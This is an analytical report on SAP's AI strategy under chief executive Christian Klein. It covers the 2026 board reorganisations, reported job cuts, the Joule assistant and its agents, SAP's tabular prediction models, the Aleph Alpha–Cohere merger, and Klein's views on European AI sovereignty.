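# SAP's AI leadership under Christian Klein: Joule, Aleph Alpha and European AI policy

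## SAP's business and the people who lead its AI work

SAP is a German software company based in Walldorf, near Heidelberg. Five former IBM employees founded it in 1972. It is now Europe's largest software company and employs more than 110,000 people. Its main product is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, in which a company keeps its accounts, orders, stock, purchasing and staff records.

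An ERP system holds these records as one set of data. When a warehouse worker records that a pallet has left, the software can lower the stock count, bill the customer and enter the sale in the ledger without anyone retyping the figures. The purchasing department sees the same stock count when it decides whether to reorder.

Companies rarely replace such a system. Over the years they adapt it to the way they work, write extra programs for it and connect it to their banks, suppliers and tax authorities. Replacing it means rebuilding all of that, moving old records that auditors may still ask for, and retraining the staff. If the replacement goes wrong, the company may be unable to ship goods or send invoices. Customers hesitate even when the new system also comes from SAP. The research firm Forrester wrote in *SAP Makes Significant Leadership Changes Along With Strong FY 2024 Results* that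 it had yet to see customers speed up their move from ECC, SAP's older ERP system, to the private cloud edition of its successor, S/4HANA. This caution protects SAP from competitors but also slows SAP's own plans.

### From licences to subscriptions

For most of its history SAP sold licences. A customer paid once for the right to run the software on its own computers, then paid a yearly maintenance fee. With a cloud subscription, the customer pays for as long as it uses the software, which runs in data centres that SAP or a cloud provider operates. SAP earns less at the start of a subscription but has a steadier income afterwards. It can also add features without waiting for each customer to install a new version, which is a considerable advantage for AI products because they change every few months.

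Christian Klein has spent his whole career at SAP. He started there as a student in 1999 and joined the Executive Board in 2018, where he was responsible for developing and delivering the core applications, according to SAP's *Christian Klein*. He became joint chief executive in October 2019 and has been sole chief executive since April 2020, according to E3 Magazine's *Christian Klein Is Here to Stay* (2024). In October 2020 he gave up SAP's medium-term profit targets to speed up the move to the cloud, and the share price fell by more than a fifth in a day. In January 2021 SAP began selling RISE with SAP, a subscription that combines cloud ERP with help in moving to it.

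Forrester put SAP's cloud revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024 at €4.71 billion, up 27%. SAP's current cloud backlog, the cloud revenue under contract for the next twelve months, stood at €18.08 billion at the end of the year, up 32%. In spring 2024, the Supervisory Board, which appoints and oversees the executives, had extended Klein's contract to April 2028. SAP now gives the end of his term as 2030.

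### The first AI unit

SAP's AI products depend on large language models, which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, and operate other software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agent is an AI program that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. In an ERP system, for instance, an agent might compare a supplier's invoice with the original order, ask the supplier about any difference, and then prepare the payment.

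In January 2024 Philipp Herzig became SAP's first chief AI officer, leading a new unit. The unit was responsible for everything from research and product development to introducing AI at customers, and Herzig reported directly to Klein (SAP, 2024). He had joined SAP as a student in 2009 and had since held several leadership posts, according to ITPro's *SAP just appointed its first chief AI officer*. Walter Sun, who had come from Microsoft a few months earlier, continued to lead the engineering.

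SAP's chief technology officer, Juergen Mueller, and its heads of marketing and sales left during 2024. Herzig added the technology post to his own in early 2025. In the same round of changes, Sebastian Steinhaeuser joined the Executive Board to head a new area, Strategy and Operations. TechTarget's *Changes to SAP leadership reflect AI, cloud shifts* reports that Steinhaeuser joined SAP in 2020 as Klein's chief of staff and later became chief strategy officer. Before joining SAP, he worked at the Boston Consulting Group, according to E3 Magazine. Analysts consulted by TechTarget expected the new arrangement to steady the company after a turbulent year, but it lasted little more than twelve months.

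Herzig no longer holds both titles. By October 2026 Jonathan von Rueden was chief AI officer. When SAP held its TechEd developer conference in Berlin that month, *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald, 2026) referred to Herzig as chief technology officer. SAP's list of its Extended Board, the tier of management below the Executive Board, gives Herzig only that title and does not include von Rueden, so the AI post seems to rank lower than it did when Herzig held it. It is unclear when von Rueden took over the post and exactly how the two divide the work.

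### The reorganisations of 2026

On 2 March 2026 Klein told staff by email that, to concentrate on AI, he would hand his oversight of sales to Thomas Saueressig, another member of the Executive Board. Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Klein Reorganizes Board to Focus on Developing AI* (2026) described the decision in the context of a sell-off in software shares by investors who feared that AI would displace business software.

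Saueressig had joined SAP in 2004 and its Executive Board in 2019, and had served at different times as chief information officer, head of product engineering and head of customer services. On 1 April he became chief customer officer, in charge of a new Customer Value Group that combined sales with services and delivery. Klein argued in SAP's announcement that selling and delivering are no longer separate jobs, because a subscription business depends on customers using the software and renewing their contracts.

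The second change, on 1 July, was in product engineering, which Muhammad Alam had run until then. He had joined SAP in 2022 after 17 years at Microsoft, and from 2024 he was responsible for all its business applications worldwide. Early in 2026 SAP said that Alam would not renew his contract, for personal reasons. Klein chose not to wait for the contract to end because, according to the trade publication SAPinsider, he wanted an early and orderly handover.

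Herzig and Manoj Swaminathan took over most of Alam's organisation. Herzig received the SAP Business AI Platform, on which SAP and its customers build and govern agents and manage the data they use. His new organisation combined the core AI teams with data and analytics, parts of the older Business Technology Platform group, and the technology office he already led. Swaminathan received the SAP Autonomous Suite, a set of ready-made assistants and agents for finance, purchasing and other functions, along with the teams for finance, supply chain, personnel, customer experience and private cloud ERP. SAP (2026) had presented the platform and the suite together at Sapphire, its customer conference, weeks earlier. Michael Ameling, the Business Technology Platform's product chief, left the company.

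Reports differed on who now supervised this work. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *SAP hands AI product oversight to its CEO and COO* that oversight was passing to Klein and the company's operating leadership, which would mean Steinhaeuser. Following a report in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, it-daily wrote in *SAP CEO Christian Klein Takes Direct Control of Product Development* that both product units reported to Klein alone.

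The accounts are consistent when each unit is considered separately. Herzig and Swaminathan report to Klein, as SAPinsider also found, though it described the arrangement as transitional. Klein also took over customer support and security on an interim basis. Steinhaeuser gained the product marketing teams and a new Industry AI unit under Dominic Metzger. SAP's *Sebastian Steinhaeuser*, which describes his duties, includes marketing and Industry AI but not the platform or the suite. He is therefore responsible for part of the AI business, while Klein oversees the main products.

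Alam is still a member of the Executive Board. SAP's profile page, *Muhammad Alam*, now lists his area as "Product Experience & Advisory", which covers how customers adopt its products and what SAP can learn from usage data. It-daily reported that fewer than 2,000 people were left in his division. SAP lists his term as ending in 2027, and Dina (2026), in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom*, gives the month as March. Early reports that he was on his way out were right about the outcome, but he lost most of his duties about nine months before he is due to leave the board.

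A reasonable argument for the new structure is that an agent working across purchasing and finance needs the same data and security rules in both, and separate product teams tend to build these separately. ERP Today's *SAP Announced Product Leadership Reorganizations Around AI and the Autonomous Suite* predicted clearer responsibility for each half of the work, but warned that such a large change could slow decisions and distract the teams just when SAP had promised customers a great deal. SAPinsider raised the same concern. Both publications were writing within weeks of the change, before they had results to judge it by.

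On 17 November SAP (2026) announced that Saueressig would leave. He keeps his responsibilities until the end of March 2027, when he will have held the combined sales and delivery job for one year. In January he will start handing his duties over to Emmanuel Raptopoulos, who runs the customer business outside the Americas and will fill the role on an interim basis. On 1 April Saueressig will become chief executive of Ionos, a German internet and cloud provider, as trend's *Ionos holt neuen Chef vom Softwarekonzern SAP* (2026) reported.

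### Who can decide

Herzig and Swaminathan, the two people who run SAP's main AI products, have no vote on the Executive Board, the company's highest management body, which had six members in the summer of 2026. They belong to the Extended Board, whose members advise the Executive Board, prepare its decisions, carry out what it delegates and represent SAP in public. SAP states that "Decision power remains with the Executive Board".

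| Person | Area of work, December 2026 | Seat on the Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Klein | Chief executive; supervises the platform and the suite | Until 2030 |
| Sebastian Steinhaeuser | Chief operating officer; strategy, operations, IT, marketing, Industry AI | Until 2028 |
| Muhammad Alam | Product Experience & Advisory | Until 2027 |
| Thomas Saueressig | Chief customer officer; sales, services and delivery | Until the end of March 2027 |
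| Philipp Herzig | Chief technology officer; Business AI Platform | None (Extended Board) |
| Manoj Swaminathan | Autonomous Suite | None (Extended Board) |

The other two members of the Executive Board are Dominik Asam, the chief financial officer, and Gina Vargiu-Breuer, who is responsible for personnel. A proposal from Herzig that needs a board decision probably has to go through Klein. Herzig can explain SAP's technology in public and direct the engineers who build it, but he cannot commit the company to a large investment or acquisition on his own.

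The departures make Klein even more important. Alam and Saueressig have both led product engineering at SAP, and both will be gone by the spring. The Supervisory Board has begun looking for a successor to Saueressig. Unless it fills the seats in time, the Executive Board will consist of Klein and the heads of finance, operations and personnel, and only Klein will have the main product units reporting to him.

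### Job cuts in 2024 and the plan for 2027

SAP's last large restructuring began in 2024 and took more than a year. It removed about 10,000 posts and cost about €3 billion. Most of those affected left voluntarily or retrained for other work. SAP was also hiring for new roles, so its total number of employees stayed roughly level, as Dina notes.

In July 2026 SAP stopped almost all hiring and internal travel. *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, attributes the freeze to the cost of AI. Earlier that month, ERP Today had reported related measures, including a council to control outside spending and plans to monitor the company's use of tokens, the units of text that suppliers of AI models commonly charge for.

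On 26 November Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs, or 9% of its workforce. Management had asked every department to find savings. The main targets were product and engineering, along with sales. The number was not final and could change in talks with employee representatives. CNA's *SAP reportedly considering at least 10,000 job cuts in AI restructuring* (2026) said this would be the second major round in about two years.

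SAP has not confirmed the plan. It told Bloomberg that it reviews its organisation continuously, and it told the business magazine WirtschaftsWoche that it had not decided on further measures. According to Cornelißen's summary of the magazine's reporting, sources inside the company said that lists were already circulating, that some departments were to shrink by as much as 20%, and that SAP would announce the cuts with its annual results in late January 2027. The date is plausible because SAP has tended to announce restructurings at that time of year. On 30 November, Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026) still described the cuts as something SAP was considering.

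The figure of 15,000 in the coverage is an estimate of the jobs SAP has added since the 2024 programme, not of planned cuts. It comes from the German technology site heise, by way of Cornelißen.

Other evidence suggests that SAP does intend to become smaller this time. Asam told a Morgan Stanley conference in November that headcount had risen slightly during the year and that he "would be really surprised" if the trend did not reverse. He had earlier spoken of a "continuous optimization" of 1 to 2% of the workforce, or about 1,100 to 2,200 people. The reported plan is at least four times as large. Klein has suggested that traditional software development jobs at SAP could largely disappear within three to four years, according to it-daily. That would explain why engineering is a main target, though Klein is forecasting the effects of a technology he also sells.

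Sources disagree on how well the plan would spare employees in Germany. Bloomberg reported that the works council had negotiated a job guarantee until 2028. Heise called this wrong and reported that the existing agreement on job security expires at the end of 2026. In October, the Heidelberg branch of the union IG Metall had complained that the new agreement did not explicitly ban compulsory redundancies and dealt mainly with severance pay. The guarantee looks doubtful because the union's objection is specific and predates the news of the cuts. Without the guarantee, SAP could rely less on voluntary departures in Germany than it did in 2024.

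## Joule from its launch in 2023 to the agents of 2026

SAP announced Joule, its AI assistant, in September 2023. An employee could ask in ordinary language how much leave they had left, for example, and Joule would look up the answer or open the right screen. SAP added it first to its personnel software and then, during 2024, to its cloud ERP systems. These early versions mainly saved people from searching through menus and manuals.

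### AI for cloud customers only

In July 2023, two months before Joule's launch, Klein told investors that SAP would deliver its newest features, including AI, only in its public and private clouds. Public-cloud customers share one standard version of the software, while a private-cloud customer has its own system and can keep more of its adaptations. Companies that ran SAP's software on their own computers would not get the new features, even if they had just bought S/4HANA. DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP users, objected that these customers had bought S/4HANA expecting SAP to keep developing it.

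The rule has some technical justification, because SAP can update systems in its own cloud more quickly. But software on a customer's own computers can also send requests to an AI service over the internet. SAP's wish to move customers onto subscriptions probably mattered at least as much.

SAP has since kept the rule but made the move easier. In its guide to the May 2026 Sapphire conference, SAP (2026) still described its new AI tools as available in public or private cloud ERP. However, it began offering discounts to customers who switched in January 2024, and it now also offers migration assistants that help with testing and with a customer's own program code. *Agentic AI takes centre stage in SAP's autonomous enterprise push* (Tredger, 2026) reports a forecast by Marc Nolla, an SAP vice president, that agents could cut the work of a multi-year migration by 35%. Nolla was speaking at a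 sales event, but even half that saving would matter to companies that have put off the move because of its cost.

### From answers to actions

SAP announced the first agents for Joule in October 2024, including one for disputed payments and another for routine accounting. The same month, in SAP's *Third Quarter Results 2024* (2024), Klein praised the new SAP Knowledge Graph, a map of how the data and processes in SAP's software relate. At the TechEd conference in November 2025, Muhammad Alam told developers that AI was turning from a tool into a "trusted teammate", according to SAP (2025).

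By then Klein had already concluded that something was wrong. In May 2026 he said he had realised this "eight, nine months ago", around late summer 2025, as Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026) reported. Users liked parts of Joule but found its answers to business questions too unreliable. SAP had separate products for building agents, holding business data and governance, and the three were barely connected. Klein admitted that a customer could build an agent on Anthropic's model alone and get the same results as on SAP's platform. He called this a "Code Red moment" and brought the company's engineers together to build a replacement.

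SAP presented the replacement, called Autonomous Enterprise, at Sapphire. Employees use it through Joule Work to ask questions, hand tasks to agents and share "spaces", pages that Joule assembles from company data. The agents in the Autonomous Suite cover finance, purchasing, supply chain, personnel and customer experience. Developers build further agents in Joule Studio, part of the Business AI Platform. SAP began rolling out Joule Work to all customers in October 2026. It runs on the web, on phones and by voice, and it connects to Microsoft's Office 365 and to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, according to MacDonald.

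### How Joule might handle an overdue payment

Suppose a customer is three weeks late paying a €40,000 invoice, and a finance employee asks Joule what to do. SAP's descriptions of Joule and the way such agents generally work suggest the following sequence.

Joule sends the employee's question to a language model, along with a list of functions the model can choose from. The model identifies the customer and the type of task, then returns the name of a function, such as one that lists unpaid invoices, with the customer's details filled in. Ordinary software runs the function, and the model has no direct access to the ledger.

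Joule finds the right records using the Knowledge Graph, which covers more than 7 million data fields and more than 50,000 programming interfaces, according to *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action* (Taylor, 2026). Joule has to connect the word "overdue", for instance, to the due date, the agreed payment terms and any payment received but not yet matched to an invoice.

The search runs with the employee's existing permissions, so someone who may see only the German accounts should get no French invoices from Joule. The records then go back to the language model, which summarises them and proposes a next step, perhaps a reminder, a phone call or a stop on further deliveries.

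Customers set how much an agent does next without a human. A company might let the agent send first reminders automatically but require a manager's approval before the agent blocks deliveries. The ERP system carries out the chosen step through its normal workflow and records it in the same audit trail as manual steps.

Klein relies on that last stage when he argues that SAP's agents are dependable. Language models "only give you the most likely answer", he told customers in October, whereas SAP's application workflows follow fixed rules. A fixed workflow can stop an agent from posting an entry that breaks accounting rules. But if the model picks the wrong customer, or overlooks a complaint that explains why the customer has not paid, the workflow will follow its rules and still send an unwarranted reminder. Manoj Swaminathan promised "the right answer, every single time" at TechEd and pointed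 to the agents' ISO and SOC compliance. Those standards mostly concern how a company manages and secures its systems, and they do not measure how often an agent is right.

SAP lets customers choose among more than 70 language models. Its catalogue has included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. Swaminathan said the choice makes customers less dependent on one supplier and helps them control costs, since a cheap model may be good enough to sort invoices.

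### Predicting a missing value

The finance department might also ask when the customer will pay, a question to which language models are less suited. The answer depends on patterns across thousands of past invoices. The usual method is to train a separate model for each such table of records, most often gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. This works well but can take specialists weeks for every new question.

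SAP's researchers have built a model that needs no training on the company's own data. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes complete rows as examples and predicts the missing value in another row. For the late invoice, the examples would be old invoices with known payment dates.

ConTextTab first converts every cell into a list of numbers. A small language model does this for text, so terms with similar meanings get similar numbers. Dates and amounts have their own encodings, and each cell's numbers also reflect its column heading. The network then alternates between comparing the cells within a row and comparing the rows with each other. An incomplete row can draw on the example rows but not on other incomplete rows. The final stage produces a category, such as "high risk", or a number.

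The researchers trained the network on 2.18 million real tables by repeatedly hiding values in one column and having it predict them. They then tested it on 203 datasets. On CARTE, a set of tables with a lot of meaningful text, ConTextTab classified 76.9% of cases correctly on average. The best of the tuned tree models reached 75.9%, and TabPFN, a similar network that ignores column names, reached 72.3%. AutoGluon, which combines many models, did better than all of them, with 78.7%. On very large tables the tuned tree models still performed better than ConTextTab, and Spinaci and colleagues found that no network of this kind had yet scaled well to such data. This is a limitation for SAP, whose larger customers have many millions of invoices.

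SAP turned ConTextTab into a product, SAP-RPT-1, in November 2025. It comes in a free open version and two commercial ones, the larger of which accepts up to 65,536 example rows. In *Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (2026), Lal, who works at Microsoft, compared the open version with tuned tree models on artificial data that imitated SAP tables. The comparison included the late-payment question.

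| Task | Measure | SAP-RPT-1 (open version) | Best tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until a customer pays | Average error | 6.2 days | 4.5 days |
| Payment risk (low, medium, high) | AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.891 | 0.935 |
| Faulty records | AUC | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| Future orders | Share of variation explained | 78% | 89% |

The gap was smaller with only 100 example rows, where SAP's model scored 0.856 on the faulty records and the tree model scored 0.871. Lal recommends SAP-RPT-1 for quick trials and small datasets, and trained tree models where accuracy matters most. The results may not carry over to real companies, because artificial data contain only the patterns their designer put in, and Lal did not test the larger commercial version.

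SAP has continued this work with *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026), which uses a language model to read a sample of rows before it encodes the rest, so that an ambiguous entry gets the meaning it has in that table. This helped most when tables contained a lot of text and there were few examples. In July 2026, SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs, the German company behind TabPFN.

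### Klein's case for business context

In *SAP CEO*, a commentary published in Fortune in May, Klein (2026) argues that AI companies are competing to offer better chat interfaces and more capable agents when businesses need AI that can work out the consequences of a decision. His example is a supplier that fails to deliver an important part. Most AI systems can summarise the problem, he writes, but a useful one would also find the affected production runs, check stock worldwide, compare other suppliers and estimate the cost. That information is in a company's business systems, along with the rules on who may approve what. Klein concludes that AI will make those systems more important.

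His own account of the "Code Red moment" partly supports this argument. SAP's customers had capable models in 2025, but the agents still disappointed them because the models lacked the business data. Yet owning the system that holds this data gave SAP no automatic advantage. For roughly two years after Joule's launch, it failed to connect the data properly to its agents.

SAP's research on tables measured the value of context on a small scale. When Spinaci and colleagues replaced column names with meaningless labels, ConTextTab's accuracy on CARTE fell by about one percentage point. When they also tried replacing the text in the cells with arbitrary codes, it fell by 2.7 points. These are modest effects on a narrow task. A better test of Klein's claim would give the same language model the same finance tasks with and without SAP's Knowledge Graph, but SAP presented no such comparison at its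 October events.

It is also uncertain how much of the context belongs to SAP. Manuals and forums have described the standard tables in its software for decades, and general language models have learned from them. Outsiders know much less about each company's own habits, such as which customers always get an extra week to pay. Emmanuel Raptopoulos, Saueressig's interim successor, told Computer Weekly that companies often don't record such rules in any manual, so the software has to learn them from what employees do. SAP's product for this, Signavio, analyses how work moves through a company. Raptopoulos acknowledged that some customers use Celonis's rival product instead.

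### What customers have done with Joule so far

On 7 October Klein said that SAP had created more than 20 assistants, each covering an area of work such as sourcing, and over 200 agents. Three weeks later Swaminathan announced 40 assistants and 300 agents, but that count included agents from SAP's partners. Klein is aiming for more than 400 agents by the end of the year, though he has said that the number matters less than the results.

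Swaminathan said a new assistant for group accounts can cut the time needed to close the books by up to 68%, and that another can lower the total cost of purchases by 15%. In its reports of the event, SAP does not say which companies achieved these results or how it measured them. The 68% may come from one unusually good case. The customers who appeared at the October events were more cautious in their statements in SAP (2026) and MacDonald's report.

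| Customer | What it reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Novartis (medicines) | Recently began a pilot of the sourcing assistant, which it helped to develop |
| Bosch (engineering) | Has tested Joule Work and the first agents; daily use is the next step |
| Nestlé (food) | Described how an assistant can rank overdue payments by risk and suggest what to do |
| Morgan Foods (food) | Is preparing its systems for agents |
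| CONA Services (IT) | Plans to explore and test Joule over the coming months |
| Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen (electrical equipment) | Gets answers in seconds that used to take up to an hour |

Reinhausen gives the clearest evidence of a benefit, which is in finding information. None of the six reported that agents were doing a large share of its work unsupervised. More than 150 customers had joined the early testing programme for Joule Work by late October, a small number for a company that says it has over 400 million users.

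SAP's largest test of Joule is on its own staff. Klein said its 110,000 employees use Joule for hundreds of thousands of tasks a day, which works out at between two and nine tasks each. He said Joule had raised productivity in personnel, finance and purchasing by over 20%. SAP has not explained how it calculated this figure, and it has an interest in reporting a large gain because it sells Joule. The figure is consistent with management's view that SAP can run with fewer people, the view behind the reported job cuts.

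### Prices and sales

SAP has included basic Joule functions in its cloud subscriptions and charged extra for more advanced ones, paid for with credits called AI units. An agent that runs all day can therefore cost a customer far more than an employee's occasional question. This arrangement also makes SAP's sales figures hard to interpret, because a customer can sign an order that includes AI and hardly use it. Klein said in SAP's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results* that orders that included AI made up two thirds of the value of cloud orders in the fourth quarter of 2025.

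In the third quarter of 2026 SAP's revenue passed €10 billion for the first time. Cloud revenue grew by 26% to €6.67 billion, and the current cloud backlog by 28% to €24.1 billion. Klein told analysts that AI was the main reason customers moved to the cloud that quarter and that hundreds had bought new subscriptions to get Joule (Wheatley, 2026, *SAP delivers record quarterly revenue*). Holger Mueller of the technology research firm Constellation Research said that the record strongly supported SAP's AI strategy, but that its cloud business in North America was relatively weak.

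The figures are good but are weak evidence that AI caused the growth. The backlog was growing by 32% at the end of 2024, from a smaller base, when SAP had barely introduced its first agents. SAP's plan to end standard maintenance for the older ECC system at the end of 2027 gives customers another reason to move. One-off factors also helped the quarter. 鲍 (2026), in *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元，云积压订单增长28%再新高*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, notes that SAP booked delayed revenue from customers who had recovered from financial trouble. Prior Labs and two other newly bought companies added €49 million in revenue but reduced operating profit by €59 million.

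### Could AI companies displace SAP?

In the first half of 2026, investors worried that AI would take business away from SAP. The share price fell below €130 in July, and by late October it had recovered by more than half, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026).

In the case of the overdue payment, the worry is that an AI company could sell an agent that answers the employee's question, fetches the figures from SAP in the background and also works with the employer's other software. The employee would rarely open an SAP screen. SAP would still earn money from the ledger, but the AI company could take most of the new spending. Agents that replace employees would also reduce the bill for customers who pay by the number of users. Some investors even expect AI to make programming so cheap that companies can write their own business software.

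Klein answers that agents need what SAP already has, including permissions, approval rules and reliable records. This is a convincing argument against the idea that companies will soon write their own ERP systems. Even if code were free, most of the obstacles to replacing an ERP system would remain, and someone would still have to answer for mistakes. But if agents can cut the work of moving to S/4HANA by a third, similar agents might one day make it easier to leave SAP.

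His answer is weaker against outside agents that work on top of SAP's software, because they can use the same records and obey the same permissions if the customer gives them access. SAP has chosen to cooperate with these competitors by letting Joule exchange tasks with other companies' agents, and Klein says SAP is not competing with the makers of language models. He is betting that customers will prefer agents that come ready-made with the software. Claire Dickson, technology chief of the consumer health company Haleon, told Computer Weekly that her company wants such agents because it does not want to build huge numbers of them itself.

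The recovery in the share price does not show whether customers are turning away from SAP. SAP had spent about €4.2 billion on buying back its own shares by the end of September, which supports the price. The cloud backlog covers only the next twelve months, and companies take years to replace an ERP system, so orders could stay strong long after customers had begun to consider other suppliers. If employees were turning to another company's assistant for their daily work, their use of Joule would fall much earlier. In October, SAP disclosed how often its own staff use Joule, but not how often its customers do.

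## Aleph Alpha and whether Europe should build its own AI models

In July 2023 SAP bought stakes in three makers of language models: Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg; Anthropic, from San Francisco; and Cohere, then based in both San Francisco and Toronto. SAP did not disclose the price or size of the stakes. It wanted several suppliers whose models it could build into its own software.

Aleph Alpha was the only European company among them. It had trained a model equally on several European languages, and customers could install its software on their own computers instead of sending data to the cloud. This appealed to public authorities and regulated companies that worried about digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data, computers and software they depend on.

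### The $500 million round

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million. According to Allen & Overy, the law firm that advised SAP on the round, the money came from seven new investors and the existing ones. The investors included SAP, Bosch Ventures, the computer maker HPE and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland.

The announced total included research, business and licensing commitments as well as equity, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. A company can spend equity as it likes, but it has to earn licensing money by delivering something the customer can use. German press reports have put the equity at roughly €110 million, less than a quarter of the total. If that is right, Aleph Alpha had far less money for training large models than the announced sum suggested. SAP's share of the round is not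 public.

Little of Aleph Alpha's work seems to have reached SAP's products. Constellation Research's *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha to form US AI counterweight* (2026) lists SAP as an Aleph Alpha customer but does not say what SAP used. In late 2023, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, had talked enthusiastically about combining SAP's business processes with one of his models. In July 2024, Färbinger (2024) complained in *AI, Money, and Community* that SAP had formed partnerships with almost every AI company, but no deep ones. He suggested that Aleph Alpha could have built a language model for the tools customers use to manage their SAP cloud systems. He thought SAP's caution had damaged a European AI company that needed money and a demanding partner.

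The criticism is fair about the partnership, but SAP probably could not have made Aleph Alpha competitive. A closer partnership might also have left Joule dependent on a supplier that was falling behind. By spreading its money, SAP could use whichever models turned out best.

### From language models to a merger

Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models in September 2024 and turned to PhariaAI, a platform on which customers could run AI applications with other companies' models. Andrulis argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. The company's 2023 revenue was less than €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), so it could not pay for expensive training runs out of sales.

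The Schwarz Group, which held about 20% of the shares, gained influence over Aleph Alpha's strategy and appointments. Reto Spoerri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as joint chief executive in August 2025. In October Andrulis had to step down, and Ilhan Scheer, previously chief growth officer, took over alongside Spoerri. Early in 2026 Aleph Alpha cut around 50 jobs. Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he had left for good, and The Decoder reports that he soon announced a new AI company with the consulting firm Roland Berger.

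On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced they would combine. They described the deal as an alliance, but a person familiar with it told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that Cohere, the much larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The reported terms support this, since Cohere's shareholders were to own about 90% of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Aleph Alpha brought contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and the German government said it intended to become an anchor customer.

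The Schwarz Group promised €500 million, or about $600 million, towards Cohere's next funding round. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this "structured financing", a term that can cover loans and conditional payments as well as shares. The merged company is to offer its AI on STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's cloud service.

The two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that the combined company would keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and use Heidelberg as a research centre. Scheer is to become chief operating officer and Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha co-founder, chief research officer. The deal still needed regulatory approval. The companies expected to complete it by the end of the year, but there was no sign by early December that they had.

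SAP has invested in both Cohere and Aleph Alpha, so it should end up with a single stake in the merged company unless it has since sold its shares. The size of the stake is unknown. Reports valued the merged company at about $20 billion, which would make the 10% for Aleph Alpha's shareholders worth about $2 billion. The $20 billion valuation is more than 80 times Cohere's annual recurring revenue of $240 million, so it depends heavily on future growth.

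Aleph Alpha's history is useful but ambiguous evidence for Klein's argument about European AI. A well-connected German company could not keep up with American laboratories. But Aleph Alpha had little equity and almost no sales, and the French company Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of €21 billion, despite facing the same American competition.

### Klein on data centres, computing and models

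Klein's views on the subject seem to have changed sharply during 2025. Some of the confusion about them comes from reports that do not distinguish ordinary cloud data centres, which store companies' data and run their software, from the specialised computing needed to train and run AI models.

In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, CNBC asked Klein about Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres. He said he would "absolutely support" a European counterpart, according to NBC Philadelphia's *CEOs sound an AI rallying cry for Europe*. But he said Europe lacked someone with the authority to order public agencies across the union to digitise, and its start-ups lacked a single market to grow in. He did not think money was the main obstacle. In supporting a European Stargate, he was therefore largely supporting more demand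 for software, which SAP sells.

At an investor event held by the bank BNP Paribas in June, Klein said it would be "completely crazy" to build 20 cloud data centres in France to compete with the large American providers (The Register, quoted in Evans, 2025, *The New Christian Klein*). He argued that such centres would not make Europe's car or chemical companies more competitive, and that energy was already too expensive. Evans adds that matching the American providers would cost Europe at least $100 billion a year for about a decade. But Techzine's *SAP CEO calls European plan for own cloud data centers completely crazy* reported that Klein also used the event to present partnerships with two European suppliers, Mistral and the French consultancy Capgemini, that would give customers more control over their data.

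On 3 July Klein also questioned whether Europe needed more AI data centres. The European Union had set aside €20 billion for five "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had just toured Europe saying that the continent lacked computing power. "Is this what Europe needs? I doubt it," Klein told reporters, according to Investing.com's *Europe doesn’t need more data centers for AI, SAP CEO says* (2025). He said language models were becoming commodities, so similar that buyers choose mainly on price. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched leading American models at much lower cost.

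This was a change from Davos, because Stargate is mainly a project to build AI data centres. SAP had discussed investing in a gigafactory with other German companies, but the talks failed. Irene reports in *SAP CEO rebukes Nvidia’s AI infrastructure push* that Thomas Saueressig blamed differing visions and short-term thinking. SAP then said it would supply software to such projects but would not invest in them or help run them.

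Later that month Klein gave Bloomberg another reason, PPC Land reported: Europe has less demand for the chips because few European companies train large language models. This is true, but a shortage of computing may be one reason so few of them do. Companies also need chips to run models, and agents that work all day will need many more chips.

By August 2026 Klein's emphasis had moved to people. Dobler (2026), in *Digitale Souveränität*, summarises his position: skills and control of data determine digital sovereignty, not data centres. In a conversation published by Capgemini, Klein defined sovereignty as the ability to exercise "choice, control, and governance" over data, operations, technology and legal matters while still using the best products from abroad. When people tell him Europe is behind in AI, he asks "behind what exactly?" He said Europe may have lost the race for the next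 chatbot, but it has the industrial data and expertise to lead in AI for manufacturing and other industries.

He also said in that conversation that sovereignty requires control over the entire stack, including infrastructure and AI. This is hard to reconcile with his lack of interest in who builds the infrastructure. He appears to mean that Europeans should be able to set and enforce the rules for the technology they use, whoever made it.

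Klein's views match SAP's commercial interests. If models become cheap and interchangeable, more of customers' AI spending can go to the companies that make business applications. Techzine pointed out that Huang's views match Nvidia's interests just as closely.

### SAP's sovereign AI products

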